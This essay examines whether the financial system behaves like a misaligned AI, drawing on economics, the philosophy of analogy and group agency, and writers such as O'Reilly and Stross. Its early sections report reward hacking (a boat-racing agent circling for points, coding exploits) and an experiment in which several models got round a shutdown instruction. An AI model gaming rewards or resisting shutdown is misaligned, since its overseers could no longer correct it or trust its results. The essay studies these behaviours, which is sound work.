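# Is the financial system a hostile or misaligned artificial intelligence?

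## What is the financial system, and what is a misaligned AI?

The financial system consists of the banks, funds, insurers, exchanges and markets that move savings, credit and risk between people, and the rules they work under. A misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) pursues an objective different from what the people it should serve want. Several writers argue by analogy that finance already behaves like a misaligned AI. The best-known version comes from the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, who called capital markets "the first rogue AI" in 2017.

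### What finance is for

Two economists, Merton and Bodie, in *A Conceptual Framework for Analyzing the Financial System*, describe finance by the jobs it does rather than by the organisations that do them, because the jobs change less over time and differ less between countries. The overall job is to move economic resources between places and across time when the future is uncertain. They divide it into six functions:

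- settling payments;
- pooling many people's money for large undertakings, and dividing ownership into pieces small enough for one person to hold;
- transferring resources through time and between regions and industries;
- managing risk;
- producing prices that help other people make decisions;
- handling the incentive problems that arise when one party to a deal knows more than the other, or acts on the other's behalf.

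A single mortgage involves all six. Suppose a couple borrows $300,000 for thirty years at a fixed 6 per cent. They owe about $1,799 a month, and $1,500 of the first payment is interest. In the United States a few decades ago, the money might have come from a savings and loan association, or "thrift", which took deposits from many small savers and lent them to home-buyers. Few of those savers had $300,000 to spare, and fewer still would have waited thirty years to get it back. So the thrift pooled the deposits, let savers withdraw at short notice, and held the long loan itself. This let the couple buy a house decades before they could have saved for one.

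The lender also takes on the risk that the couple stops paying. Merton and Bodie point out that a risky loan plus a loan guarantee equals a default-free loan. So anyone who lends to a borrower who might default is both making a safe loan and selling insurance against default. If a borrower certain to repay would pay 5 per cent, the extra percentage point on the couple's loan is roughly the price of the insurance. The couple also know more about their jobs and spending than the lender does, so the lender checks their income and takes the house as security.

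The chain later grew longer through securitisation, in which a lender bundles the couple's loan with thousands of others and sells investors securities that pay out of the monthly payments. Mutual funds and pension funds then supply money that once came from depositors, while brokers and investment banks compete with thrifts for the fees on arranging and servicing loans. Some of the money may come from a teacher whose pension contributions bought a small share of the mortgage. Investors trade the securities at a market price, and when they demand a higher return, the next couple pays a higher mortgage rate.

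Merton and Bodie also hold that innovation and competition make institutions better at these functions over time, but listing the functions doesn't show that institutions improve at them. They wrote well before 2008, when losses on securitised American mortgages fed a worldwide banking crisis.

### Institutions, markets and the system

The couple's mortgage passes through things of quite different kinds, and people who talk about what "finance" does often run them together.

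The thrift is a financial institution, a single organisation whose managers decide whom to lend to and can answer for those decisions. The trading of mortgage securities is a market, which has no such managers. A company may run an exchange and write its trading rules, but that company is itself an institution. The price of a security results from many separate decisions to buy and sell, and no one person sets it. The financial system includes both institutions and markets. Merton and Bodie (2004), in *The Design of Financial Systems*, also count products, services, regulatory rules and the accounting system as parts of its structure. They add that governments and families perform financial functions too; in many farming economies, the family provides the pension.

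Evidence that a bank tries to survive is not evidence that the financial system does. When American thrifts got into serious trouble in the 1970s and 1980s, the government spent heavily trying to save them. Meanwhile, as Merton and Bodie point out, other arrangements were taking over the thrifts' two main jobs, making long fixed-rate home loans and providing safe accounts for small savers, so a thrift could fail without the country losing its supply of mortgages.

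The system can also produce results that no institution in it intends. In a bank run, a solvent bank fails because a rumour of failure makes its depositors all withdraw at once. Merton and Bodie stress that each depositor can be rational and know that the bank would survive if everybody stayed calm. Once others are withdrawing, it still makes sense to withdraw. Deposit insurance is one remedy because it removes the reason to run. Someone who calls finance misaligned needs to say whether they mean a bank, a market or the whole system, because what is true of one may be false of the others.

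### A high score and a failed task

*Learning from Learning Machines* (LaCroix and Bengio, 2020) calls an artificial system aligned when it reliably implements human values. Aligning a system is difficult because designers have to put what they want into a form a machine can use. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, that form is a numerical reward. This is easy for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but nobody knows how to write down a reward for most of what people care about.

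The standard example of misalignment is a boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The company trained the agent on CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats around a course. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress around it, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the racing. The agent instead settled in a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its turns to catch them as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, without needing to finish the race.

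The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the fast finish the designers wanted. The software did not malfunction. DeepMind (2020) explains that the points for hitting blocks changed the optimal policy, so going in circles became the right answer to the problem the designers had posed.

A flawed proxy doesn't guarantee this outcome. OpenAI's post acknowledges that proxies often work well, and learners differ in how readily they exploit a bad one. *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit that EleutherAI, a research group, built to study "reward hacking", which means collecting the reward without doing the task. The group found it harder than expected to get models to learn reward hacking through reinforcement learning. In separate fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models carried reward hacking over to other coding problems much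 more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

Economists had long known a version of this problem, which they call the principal-agent problem. When one person hires another to act for them, no contract can cover every situation, so the person hired may do what the contract rewards instead of what the employer hoped for. LaCroix and Bengio, drawing on work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, treat a badly specified reward as the counterpart of an incomplete contract.

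We know what the boat's designers wanted, but nobody wrote down a single purpose for the financial system. Anyone who calls it misaligned therefore has to say whom it should serve and what those people want from it. Merton and Bodie's six functions are one candidate for that purpose.

### Resources, correction and hostility

The worry about more capable AI systems rests on what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) goes through the usual examples. A robot meant to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being destroyed, because it can't fetch the coffee if it no longer exists. A machine whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips has a reason to stop anyone rewriting that goal, because it would probably make fewer paperclips afterwards. Resources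 and information help with both goals and with nearly any other. The reasoning assumes only that an agent chooses means to its ends, not that it has a survival instinct or is greedy. If the reasoning is right, designers have to build in what AI researchers call "corrigibility", which includes tolerating programmers' attempts to alter the system or turn it off.

How much it predicts is in dispute. Tarsney finds "an element of truth" in it, but shows that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing something about its final goals. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that an agent with random desires would be biased towards certain choices, including those that preserve its existing desires.

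*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that an agent won't necessarily resist shutdown just because staying switched on helps it with some goal. It may have other goals, such as respect for human preferences, that favor allowing shutdown. The claim that an agent will gather resources needs a further argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a well-known theorem by Turner and colleagues, on which optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown, and points out that they only conjectured, without extended argument, that the result extends to accumulating resources.

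Some experimental evidence suggests that a system pursuing a goal may obstruct correction simply because correction interrupts the goal. Thorstad discusses a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all since superseded) got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply cut that to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When a team at Google DeepMind later told three models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. This looks more like a program finishing its assigned task under unclear instructions than a drive to survive, which is close to Thorstad's reading.

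None of this involves ill will. A system is hostile only if harming people is one of its aims. In an exchange that Caplan (2016) published, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this with the paperclip machine, which doesn't hate anyone but could make paperclips out of the atoms in people's bodies. The boat in the lagoon hit other boats while pursuing a reward for hitting targets. A rough test is whether the system would stop doing harm once the harm no longer served another goal. A bank that evicts a family to recover a loan would have done better if the family had kept paying. A bank that spent its own money to make families homeless, with nothing to gain, would be hostile. The difference may not matter to the family, but it affects the remedy. New incentives can stop an indifferent system from doing harm, whereas a hostile one would look for another way to do it.

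### How to judge an argument from analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by the philosopher Paul Bartha, describes the parts of an argument by analogy in terms drawn largely from John Maynard Keynes and Mary Hesse. The source has some feature that someone wants to infer in the target. Accepted similarities between the two make up the positive analogy, and accepted differences make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy contains features of the source that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target. The argument concludes that the target plausibly has one of these neutral features. In 1785, for example, Thomas Reid argued that the other planets may support life because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several of them have moons. When the financial system is compared to a misaligned AI, the AI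 is the source, the financial system is the target, and the inferred feature might be resistance to correction.

LaCroix and Bengio summarise eight guidelines that Bartha collected from the literature. An analogy gets stronger with more similarities, and weaker with more differences or more ignorance about either side. Weaker conclusions are easier to support, and several analogies that point to the same conclusion strengthen each other. The other three guidelines matter most here. Causal similarities count for more than non-causal ones, structural similarities count for more than superficial ones, and every similarity or difference has to be relevant to the conclusion. Bartha shows why relevance matters with an absurd example from Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same formal properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same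 colour often gather in groups, but that gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

Bartha concedes that the guidelines are often too vague to help much, and they can conflict. For example, the philosopher Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument "not unplausible" because it concluded so little, while John Stuart Mill apparently rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. Hesse's conditions are stricter. The known similarities must be causally connected to the inferred feature, and the target must not be known to lack any essential property or cause found in the source. Bartha thinks the causal condition is too strict as a general rule, since Benjamin Franklin used a long list of similarities between lightning and laboratory electricity to infer that metal points would attract lightning, without knowing a cause.

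For finance, though, the causal condition seems right, because the alarming conclusions about AI depend on what causes its behaviour. An AI that resists shutdown does so because it selects actions by their effect on a goal, and shutdown would interfere with that goal. To apply this conclusion to finance, someone has to show that a bank, a market or the whole system selects actions in the same way. The speed, complexity and computerisation of modern trading don't show this.

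Analogies can also persuade without supporting an inference of this kind. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) cites Hesse's example of people comparing the state and its citizens to a father and his children to draw moral conclusions about how state and citizen should treat each other. The phrase "hostile AI" can similarly persuade a reader who has never asked about causes.

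LaCroix and Bengio apply the guidelines to their own comparison of machine learning with economic life, which they use to argue about how society should write its rules. They argue that both kinds of system adapt, seek to optimise a reward under constraints, and ought to benefit society, and that the alignment problem in machine learning matches the principal-agent problem in economics. They judge the argument strong but acknowledge that they have listed no negative analogy. Without a list of the differences, readers can't check Hesse's condition that nothing essential is missing. The entries in their table describe economic agents, which optimise a reward within legal limits, although the heading reads "Economic Systems". That is a fair description of a corporation, but extending it to a market or to the financial system as a whole would take a further argument.

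## Who calls finance a hostile AI, and what do they claim?

O'Reilly makes the comparison at length in *Our Skynet Moment*, chapter 11 of his 2017 book *WTF? What's the Future and Why It's Up to Us*. (Skynet is the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.) The chapter begins at Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest camp in New York, where O'Reilly saw signs about debt, medical bills and lost jobs. Scientists and entrepreneurs have since warned that AI might one day escape control. O'Reilly thinks they may be too late, because such a machine already exists and people call it "the market".

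The famous phrase "the first rogue AI, hostile to humanity" comes from O'Reilly's *What'd I miss?*, an essay looking back on 2017, written after the book came out. O'Reilly immediately adds that this is "an extravagant claim". The chapter is less blunt, describing the market as "on its way to becoming" the rogue AI of science fiction.

### O'Reilly's argument, step by step

Writers on AI usually distinguish narrow systems, which do one kind of task, from general ones, which could learn any task. O'Reilly adds a "hybrid" kind, in which software pools the decisions of very many people and then influences what they do next. Google and Facebook are early examples. A financial market also fits, since it turns millions of opinions into prices that people then act on. According to O'Reilly, programs already made more than half of all stock trades. He compares the people inside such a system to the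 bacteria in a human gut, but concedes that this is "at best a metaphor".

Parts of this hybrid had also become too complicated for the people running it to understand. Before 2008, banks sold collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which divide the payments from a pool of loans into slices. O'Reilly quotes a 2009 speech in which John Thain, the former head of Merrill Lynch, said that even one of America's fastest machines needed about three hours to model a single CDO slice, and that almost nobody understood what they were doing with these securities.

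A market can be fast and complex without having an objective. To describe the market's objective, O'Reilly borrows the computing term "fitness function", the score a program uses to decide which of its attempts to keep. Following the political economist Mark Blyth, he says that Western governments steered their economies towards full employment after the Second World War. This worked until wages and prices began pushing each other up, and from the 1970s governments aimed for low inflation instead.

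Then came shareholder value, the doctrine that managers should run a company to maximise the wealth of its shareholders, usually measured by the share price. O'Reilly traces it through three events:

- In 1970 the economist Milton Friedman argued in the *New York Times Magazine* that executives should make money for shareholders and leave good causes alone. Shareholders could then choose their own charities.
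- In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling described managers as agents with reasons to look after themselves at the owners' expense, for instance by awarding themselves perks. This is the principal-agent problem again. Their readers concluded that companies should pay managers mostly in shares.
- In 1981 Jack Welch, head of General Electric, announced that the company would sell or close units with low margins or low growth. Whether a unit gave a town useful jobs would no longer be a reason to keep it.

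Welch's speech is the "Skynet moment" of the title. O'Reilly thinks that from then on the rule could enforce itself. Executives who hold shares get richer when they cut wages, because lower wages raise profits and the share price. Executives who don't care about the money can still lose their jobs or be sued if the price lags. Even founders with a controlling stake need the price to keep rising, because they pay their engineers partly in shares and can't hire the best ones otherwise. O'Reilly repeats a story from the writer Douglas Rushkoff about the unnamed head of a Fortune 100 company, who wept as she described trying to bring social value into its decisions. "The market" punished the company so quickly that she had to reverse course. The story is second-hand, but it illustrates O'Reilly's mechanism better than the figures do.

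O'Reilly concludes that the financial market once served trade in goods and services but now controls it. He says Google, Facebook and Amazon are also collective intelligences, but depend on the share price. He counts as part of the market speed traders, corporate raiders, venture capitalists, pension funds under pressure to earn the returns they have promised, and every executive who bases decisions on the stock price. As evidence of the damage, he cites the finance industry's share of corporate profits (more than 25 per cent, while employing 4 per cent of American workers), the falling share of national income that goes to wages, and the trillions that companies have spent buying back their own shares.

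### How much of this O'Reilly takes back

O'Reilly says the financial machine is "not yet intelligent or autonomous" and still depends on people. He blames the rule that companies must put short-term profit first, rather than bankers, and writes, "It isn't Wall Street per se that is becoming hostile to humanity." He thinks that Friedman, Jensen, Meckling and Welch all meant well and expected the rule to benefit society. By 2009, Welch was calling shareholder value "a dumb idea". He had retired with close to $900 million, most of it from stock options.

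In *What'd I miss?*, O'Reilly goes further and says that the thing to fear about AI is "not that it will get a mind of its own, but that it won't". His example is Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who enchants a broomstick to fetch water and then can't stop it. In an earlier interview, Reese's *A Conversation with Tim O'Reilly*, he compared the fear of rogue AI to nail-biting, a habit that relieves some other tension, such as unease about an economy that has become less equal and less fair.

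O'Reilly's evidence fits the broomstick, which does exactly what Mickey told it to do, and not Skynet, which sets out to enslave people. The chapter describes a rule that counts workers as a cost, which is indifference rather than the "disdain for human beings" it attributes to the market.

The history O'Reilly gives is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a machine that "resists all attempts to bring it back under control". Policymakers chose full employment as the target and later replaced it with low inflation, even though the change brought very high interest rates and unemployment. Perhaps nobody could make such a change now, but O'Reilly would need evidence from after 1981 to show it. Full employment is also a target for governments, while the share price is a target for companies, so calling both "the fitness function" makes it look as if a single system had a single goal throughout.

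Some organisations do well under other rules. O'Reilly's examples include REI, an outdoor-equipment retailer that returns its profits to its members, and Vanguard, a fund manager owned by its own funds. Vanguard managed more than $4 trillion when he wrote, so an organisation can ignore the master rule and still grow very large in the middle of the financial system. The economist Laura Tyson raised a different objection with him. Small businesses provide most jobs, so financial markets may matter less than he supposes. O'Reilly answers that the ideal of maximising profit has spread from financial markets to the rest of society. That may be so, but then the problem lies in an idea that many people hold, which is hard to describe as a machine.

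### Monsters, machines and capital

The complaint is much older than the vocabulary of AI. In chapter 5 of John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), men come to put tenant farmers off their land. They explain that the bank is a monster, which must have profits all the time and dies if it stops growing. When the tenants object that a bank is only made of men, the visitors reply that every man in the bank may hate what it does, and the bank does it anyway. Men made it, but they can't control it. (The speakers are the ones carrying out the evictions, so it suits them that nobody is to blame.)

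Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), made the point more generally in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He argued that an organisation that uses people as cogs and levers works as a machine, and that it hardly matters that the parts are flesh and blood. He counted corporations and armies among these machines. He warned that people would get the right answers from them only by asking the right questions, which is close to what O'Reilly means by the broomstick.

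The philosopher Nick Land makes the claim literally. In a 2017 interview, he said that capitalism and AI are a single process, according to *Akseleracijos ekstazė* (Tuomas, 2022), a study of his philosophy. On this view, capital is an alien intelligence that is still building itself, and its purposes are incompatible with human ones. Land welcomes this, and it bothers him that capital remains too human. Tuomas grants that automation makes the picture more than a fantasy, but objects that Land focuses on capital's runaway growth and neglects what might stop it, such as the climate crisis.

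Land's politics moved to the authoritarian far right, yet in Lê's *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)* he claims kinship with some communists who want capitalism to speed up because they expect it to make human labour obsolete. Land cares about the speeding up itself. Lê, the interviewer, attributes it to competition, which forces producers to put most of their profits into better means of production. These bring more profits to reinvest, until improving the means of production becomes the goal. Someone could accept that description and be horrified by it, so calling capitalism an AI doesn't by itself show that it is misaligned.

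### Companies as slow AIs

Most writers in this tradition discuss companies in general and say little about finance. An early example is a 2013 blog post, Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*. It describes an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do what it likes, and raises the possibility that profit-seeking has followed the same course. In this account, companies long made the most profit by developing new products and improving customers' lives, but later became strong enough to reshape the world to suit themselves. This is exactly the form of the proxy problem, though the post describes its ideas as "hastily thrown together" and in need of about a million caveats.

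The science fiction writer Charles Stross gave the idea its best-known name, slow AI, in a talk to a hackers' congress in Germany in December 2017. Stross's *Dude, you broke the Future!* describes corporations as "very old, very slow" AIs that people invented between 1553 and 1844, when a British law let anyone create a company, as a legal person in its own right, by registering it for a fee. Companies can replace any of their workers, much as a body replaces cells, and can dismiss a chief executive who damages them. Stross thinks they all share an unstated goal of bringing in revenue, whether they make beer or sell life insurance. A company that fails to do this goes bust or is bought by a larger one.

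Stross adds that companies usually pursue their unstated goal, making money, by pursuing their stated one, as a brewer does by selling beer. But sometimes they change their surroundings so that the money comes in regardless, as carmakers did by lobbying for laws and towns that suited cars. He regards the car industry as a pure maximiser only when it is combined with the oil, road-building and accident insurance businesses that grew up around it.

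Stross and O'Reilly therefore disagree about the cause. If O'Reilly is right that the cause is a doctrine that spread after 1970, business schools could teach a different one and boards could stop paying executives in shares. If Stross is right that the cause is companies' need for revenue to survive, the problem is as old as companies, and changing the doctrine would do much less.

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, by Ted Chiang, also a science fiction writer, appeared in BuzzFeed News the same month. It starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang noticed that such an AI can solve any problem but never stops to ask whether its course of action is a good idea, as most adults have done. He calls this ability "insight" and says corporations lack it too. The people in charge presumably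 have it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. His examples are technology companies such as Uber, which persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then took the payments out of their earnings as drivers.

Chiang concludes that technology executives fear a ruthless AI because they imagine it as being like themselves, and that their fears aren't evidence of a real threat. He wants companies to recognise the consequences of what they do, but he doesn't want to abolish capitalism. Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) that a ruthless AI's resemblance to a company is no reason to think it will never exist.

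O'Reilly returned to the subject in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023), crediting Stross and writing about corporations instead of markets. He calls companies "paperclip maximizers" with an overriding command to increase profits and shareholder value. He usefully adds that the boards and executives who are supposed to restrain a company are paid in share options, which reward them for pursuing the same goal. His main example of a company resisting control is Purdue Pharma, which lobbied regulators to weaken the risk warnings planned for doctors who prescribed its opioid OxyContin. O'Reilly wants profit to be a means, like petrol on a car journey, and suggests that AI developers train systems to satisfy several goals at once. He also calls for powerful AI models to be registered and regularly audited, as public companies already are.

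*A market is a neural network* does apply the idea to markets, which on its account "have already taken over the world". But it gives them a different objective. Markets maximise whatever people will pay for, so they have supplied food and clothing and also opium and tobacco. The candidates for the rogue AI, and for its goal, now look like this:

| Writer | What is the AI? | What does it pursue? |
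| --- | --- | --- |
| O'Reilly, 2017 | Financial markets | A rising share price |
| O'Reilly, 2023 | Corporations | Profit and shareholder value |
| Stross | Corporations | Revenue |
| Chiang | Corporations, mainly in Silicon Valley | Growth and market share |
| *A market is a neural network* | Markets of all kinds | Whatever people will pay for |
| Land, as Tuomas reads him | Capital | Its own growth |

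These goals can conflict. A company can raise its revenue but reduce its profits by selling at a loss. It can also lift its share price for a while by cutting research whose results customers would have paid for later. So writers who say that we already have a misaligned AI may be describing different AIs.

### The 2026 versions

Both of the newest essays followed a burst of public alarm in September 2026, when OpenAI's safety officer and a developer at Anthropic resigned over the risks of their companies' models. In Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), Nick Couldry takes OpenAI's worries about its own models seriously but calls them a symptom and writes that "the disease is capitalism". He argues that misalignment is inevitable when companies develop extremely powerful computing almost entirely for profit, national competition and efficiency. He therefore claims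 that capitalism causes misaligned AI, not that capitalism is itself a misaligned AI.

In *The Other AIs* (2026), Meghan Houser is more suspicious of the alarm itself. She calls superintelligence an "accountability sink", Dan Davies's term for something that lets people pass on the blame until nobody has it. Talk about what an AI might decide draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do now. Houser also quotes the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does, and tries rewording it to say that a system does what it *wants* to do. She expects readers to object to "wants", with good reason, since much of the argument about finance depends on moving from what a system does to what it wants.

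### Three claims of different strength

The weakest claim is that finance optimises for the wrong thing. It requires only that people in finance pursue a target in practice that differs from what everyone else wants from them. Finance doesn't need to have a mind, or even be a single system. Nearly all of O'Reilly's evidence bears on this claim.

A stronger claim is that finance has goals independent of anyone's. Steinbeck's visitors say this about the bank, and Land says it about capital. Pointing to results that nobody wanted doesn't establish the claim, because nobody wants a bank run either, and a bank run has no goal. One would have to show that the system keeps moving towards the same result when the people in it change, or when they try to steer it elsewhere. The economist Ludwig von Mises would have rejected the claim for markets. According to Lê, he accepted that markets produce an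 order nobody designed, but held that it can always be traced back to the conscious decisions of individual people.

The strongest claim is that finance is an intelligent enemy that intends to harm people and works out how to do it. The phrases "Skynet" and "hostile to humanity" imply this, but O'Reilly, Stross and Chiang don't argue for it. Land, who sides with the alien intelligence he describes, comes closest.

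Readers can easily slide from the first claim to the third because the evidence for the first is often upsetting. Someone persuaded that share options encouraged executives to cut wages may come away believing that something is trying to harm them.

### The argument in five premises

Without the science fiction, the case that finance is a misaligned AI comes to this:

1. **Finance has a goal.** It steers towards some result, and continues to do so when different people are in charge.
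2. **It is capable.** It can reach that result in many circumstances, including new ones, and is better at this than the people who might want to stop it.
3. **The goal diverges from ours.** Pursuing it leads somewhere other than where the people finance should serve want to go.
4. **It takes wealth from them.** Finance engages in extraction, which means gaining wealth without adding an equal value for others.
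5. **It resists correction.** When governments, voters or its own staff try to change what it does, it acts to prevent them.

Calling finance *hostile* takes a sixth premise, that harming people is one of its aims. None of these writers supplies any evidence for that.

O'Reilly's argument requires "finance" to mean the same thing in every premise, but his evidence often shifts between meanings. For the second premise he relies on the speed of trading in markets. His main example for the third is General Electric, an industrial company, and for the fourth he relies on profits across the finance industry. Each premise may be true of its own subject even if no single thing is capable, misguided and rich at our expense.

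The premises also have to connect. An AI that resists shutdown for the sake of its goal has the same reason to resist other corrections. A bank, however, may lobby against a rule simply because its managers would lose their bonuses. That resistance may be very effective, but it comes from the managers' goals. It would support the fifth premise only if a goal of the bank's or the system's own were driving it.

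Not everyone has treated the fifth premise as a complaint. *The Third Artificial Intelligence*, from Asimov's Addendum, notes that the eighteenth-century political economist James Steuart thought a complex economy restrained rulers better than any constitution, because a prince who interfered with the delicate mechanism of trade would impoverish his own kingdom. Steuart therefore saw a safeguard in what O'Reilly describes as a machine nobody can control.

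### What people conclude from the likeness

People who accept that companies resemble a misaligned superintelligence disagree about what follows. Some conclude that companies pose the same kind of threat, and that governments should control them much more tightly or get rid of them. Others reply that companies have helped make people far richer over the past couple of centuries with fairly small side effects, so if this is what a misaligned superintelligence does, AI is nothing to worry about. Still others think that societies already control companies well enough to benefit from them, and hope to learn from this how to control AI. In his 2023 essay, O'Reilly also draws lessons about AI from companies, but he uses cases where control failed.

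The first of these arguments draws conclusions about companies from AI, while the other two draw conclusions about AI from companies. They also rest on different estimates of how much harm companies have done and how well governments have restrained them. Comparing companies to AI can't settle either question, and someone who thinks companies have done little harm will be reassured about AI by the same comparison that O'Reilly meant as a warning.

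## Does the financial system have goals of its own?

The argument that the financial system is a misaligned AI assumes that the system has a goal. A market can't have a goal in the sense that a bank plausibly can, although economists have shown that markets can produce results that look intended.

### How a bank can have aims of its own

A group agent is an organisation that forms beliefs and aims of its own and acts on them through its members. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, builds on a 2011 book that List wrote with a fellow philosopher, Philip Pettit. List gives three conditions that any agent must meet. It has:

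- states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs;
- states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals;
- an ability to act on its surroundings in pursuit of the goals, in line with the beliefs.

A person meets all three conditions if they want tea, believe there is some in the kitchen and go there to get it. The conditions don't include having a brain or being conscious.

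A bank can also meet the conditions for being an agent. Its loan files, accounts and estimates of default function as beliefs, and the board's targets, which often include shareholder value, function as goals. The bank acts by lending money, buying securities and repossessing houses. Nearly all of this stays in place when a new chief executive takes over. List doesn't think bitter disagreement among the staff about what the bank should do stops it from being an agent, as long as people still need to treat it as one to explain its behaviour.

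This could all be a figure of speech. "The bank wants more profit" might only be short for "its managers and shareholders want more profit". List's answer is that we have a provisional reason to believe in whatever our best explanations require. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for that reason, and economists treat firms as agents when they explain what firms do. A better theory might explain the same behaviour in terms of individual people alone. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts group agency with an account based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, which starts from individuals who synchronise their intentions.

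Voting gives a more direct reason to separate a bank's judgments from its members' judgments. Suppose a bank makes a loan only if the borrower's income is steady, the house is worth enough and the interest covers the risk. A committee of three votes on each question:

| | Steady income? | House worth enough? | Interest covers the risk? | Would this person lend? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
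| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

The borrower passes every test by two votes to one, so the bank lends, although nobody on the committee would have lent. The committee could vote on the loan itself instead, but then the bank would turn away a borrower who had passed all its tests. List cites mathematical results showing that an organisation that wants consistent judgments generally can't follow its members' opinions question by question, and in extreme cases adopts a view none of them holds. Steinbeck's visitors said that every man in the bank might hate what the bank does, and a procedure like this one could make that true without the bank being a monster.

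List also regards group agents as a special case of AI, running on people instead of electronics. If that is right, Stross's description of companies as slow AIs is more than a metaphor. But a bank could be an AI in this sense without having a bad goal or pursuing its goal very hard. For example, an executive who fears prosecution may reject a deal that would help the bank meet its targets.

### Why a market isn't an agent

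Pedestrians on a street don't form a group agent, and in List's view neither do workers on strike. Strikers coordinate and may share an aim, but each still decides and acts individually. Traders have less in common than strikers, since the buyer of a security wants a low price and the seller wants a high one.

A market contains something like beliefs. In a simple model from Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, traders bet on which of two events will happen, and prices average their opinions in proportion to their wealth. Suppose a trader with $75 thinks rain has an 80 per cent chance, and a trader with $25 thinks it has a 40 per cent chance. The price then implies a 70 per cent chance. If it rains, the first trader's share of the wealth rises from 75 to about 86 per cent, and the next day's price implies about a 74 per cent chance. Blume and Easley show that a statistician who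 started with those two theories would revise their odds in exactly the same way, using Bayes' rule.

But these prices contain no preference for rain over sunshine, so the market fails List's second condition. It also fails the third, because nobody places orders on its behalf. In Rushkoff's story, "the market" punished a chief executive who tried to bring social value into the company's decisions. Many shareholders expecting lower profits and selling would be enough to explain that, and adding another agent that disliked the new policy would explain nothing more.

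It is also hard to attribute goals to the financial system as a whole. Its many agents, including banks, regulators and central banks, often work against each other, and no board sets targets for all of them. A court can therefore fine a bank that cheats its customers, but it has no single body to hold responsible when the system as a whole crashes.

### What a perfect market maximises

Something can behave as if it had a goal without meeting List's conditions. A ball in a bowl rolls to the lowest point, and a physicist can predict where it will stop by finding the position that minimises its energy. Economists have a similar result for markets.

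In a competitive equilibrium, everyone takes prices as given. Consumers buy what they like best among the things they can afford, firms make as much profit as they can, and supply matches demand. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that under suitable conditions such an equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities:

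α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the first person's utility, a number for how satisfied they are, and α₁ is the weight it gets. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income, the extra satisfaction they would get from one more dollar. A rich person usually gets less from an extra dollar than a poor person does, so the rich person's weight is usually larger.

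This works because a shopper who has spent their money as well as possible got as much satisfaction from the last dollar they spent on bread as from the last dollar they spent on wine. Otherwise, they would have bought more of one and less of the other. Dividing each person's satisfaction by the satisfaction an extra dollar would give them converts it into dollars. Everyone who buys bread then values their last loaf at exactly its price, so moving a loaf from one person to another can't increase total satisfaction, measured in dollars.

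Suppose two people have the same tastes and logarithmic utility, so a 10 per cent increase in what they have is worth the same to them however much they already have. Together they own 100 loaves and 100 bottles of wine. One owns all the loaves and 80 bottles, and the other owns the remaining 20 bottles. They like the two goods equally and there is as much of one as of the other, so a loaf trades for a bottle. The first person therefore has 90 per cent of the wealth and the second has 10 per cent. Both want to spend half their wealth on each good, so the poorer one swaps 10 bottles for 10 loaves. The market has then split both goods 90 to 10.

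With logarithmic utility, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth, so the weights are simply the shares of wealth, 0.9 and 0.1. If the richer person gets x loaves, the sum for bread is

0.9 ln(x) + 0.1 ln(100 − x)

The weighted sum 0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln(100 − x) is largest when 0.9/x = 0.1/(100 − x), which gives x = 90. With these market weights, the 90–10 split scores 4.28 and an even split scores 3.91. With equal weights, the maximum would be at x = 50, where the score is still 3.91, and the 90–10 split would score only 3.40.

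Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, sum this up as "one dollar one vote". The formula is well suited to an argument that markets are misaligned, because it looks like the objective of a machine that counts one person's satisfaction nine times as heavily as another's.

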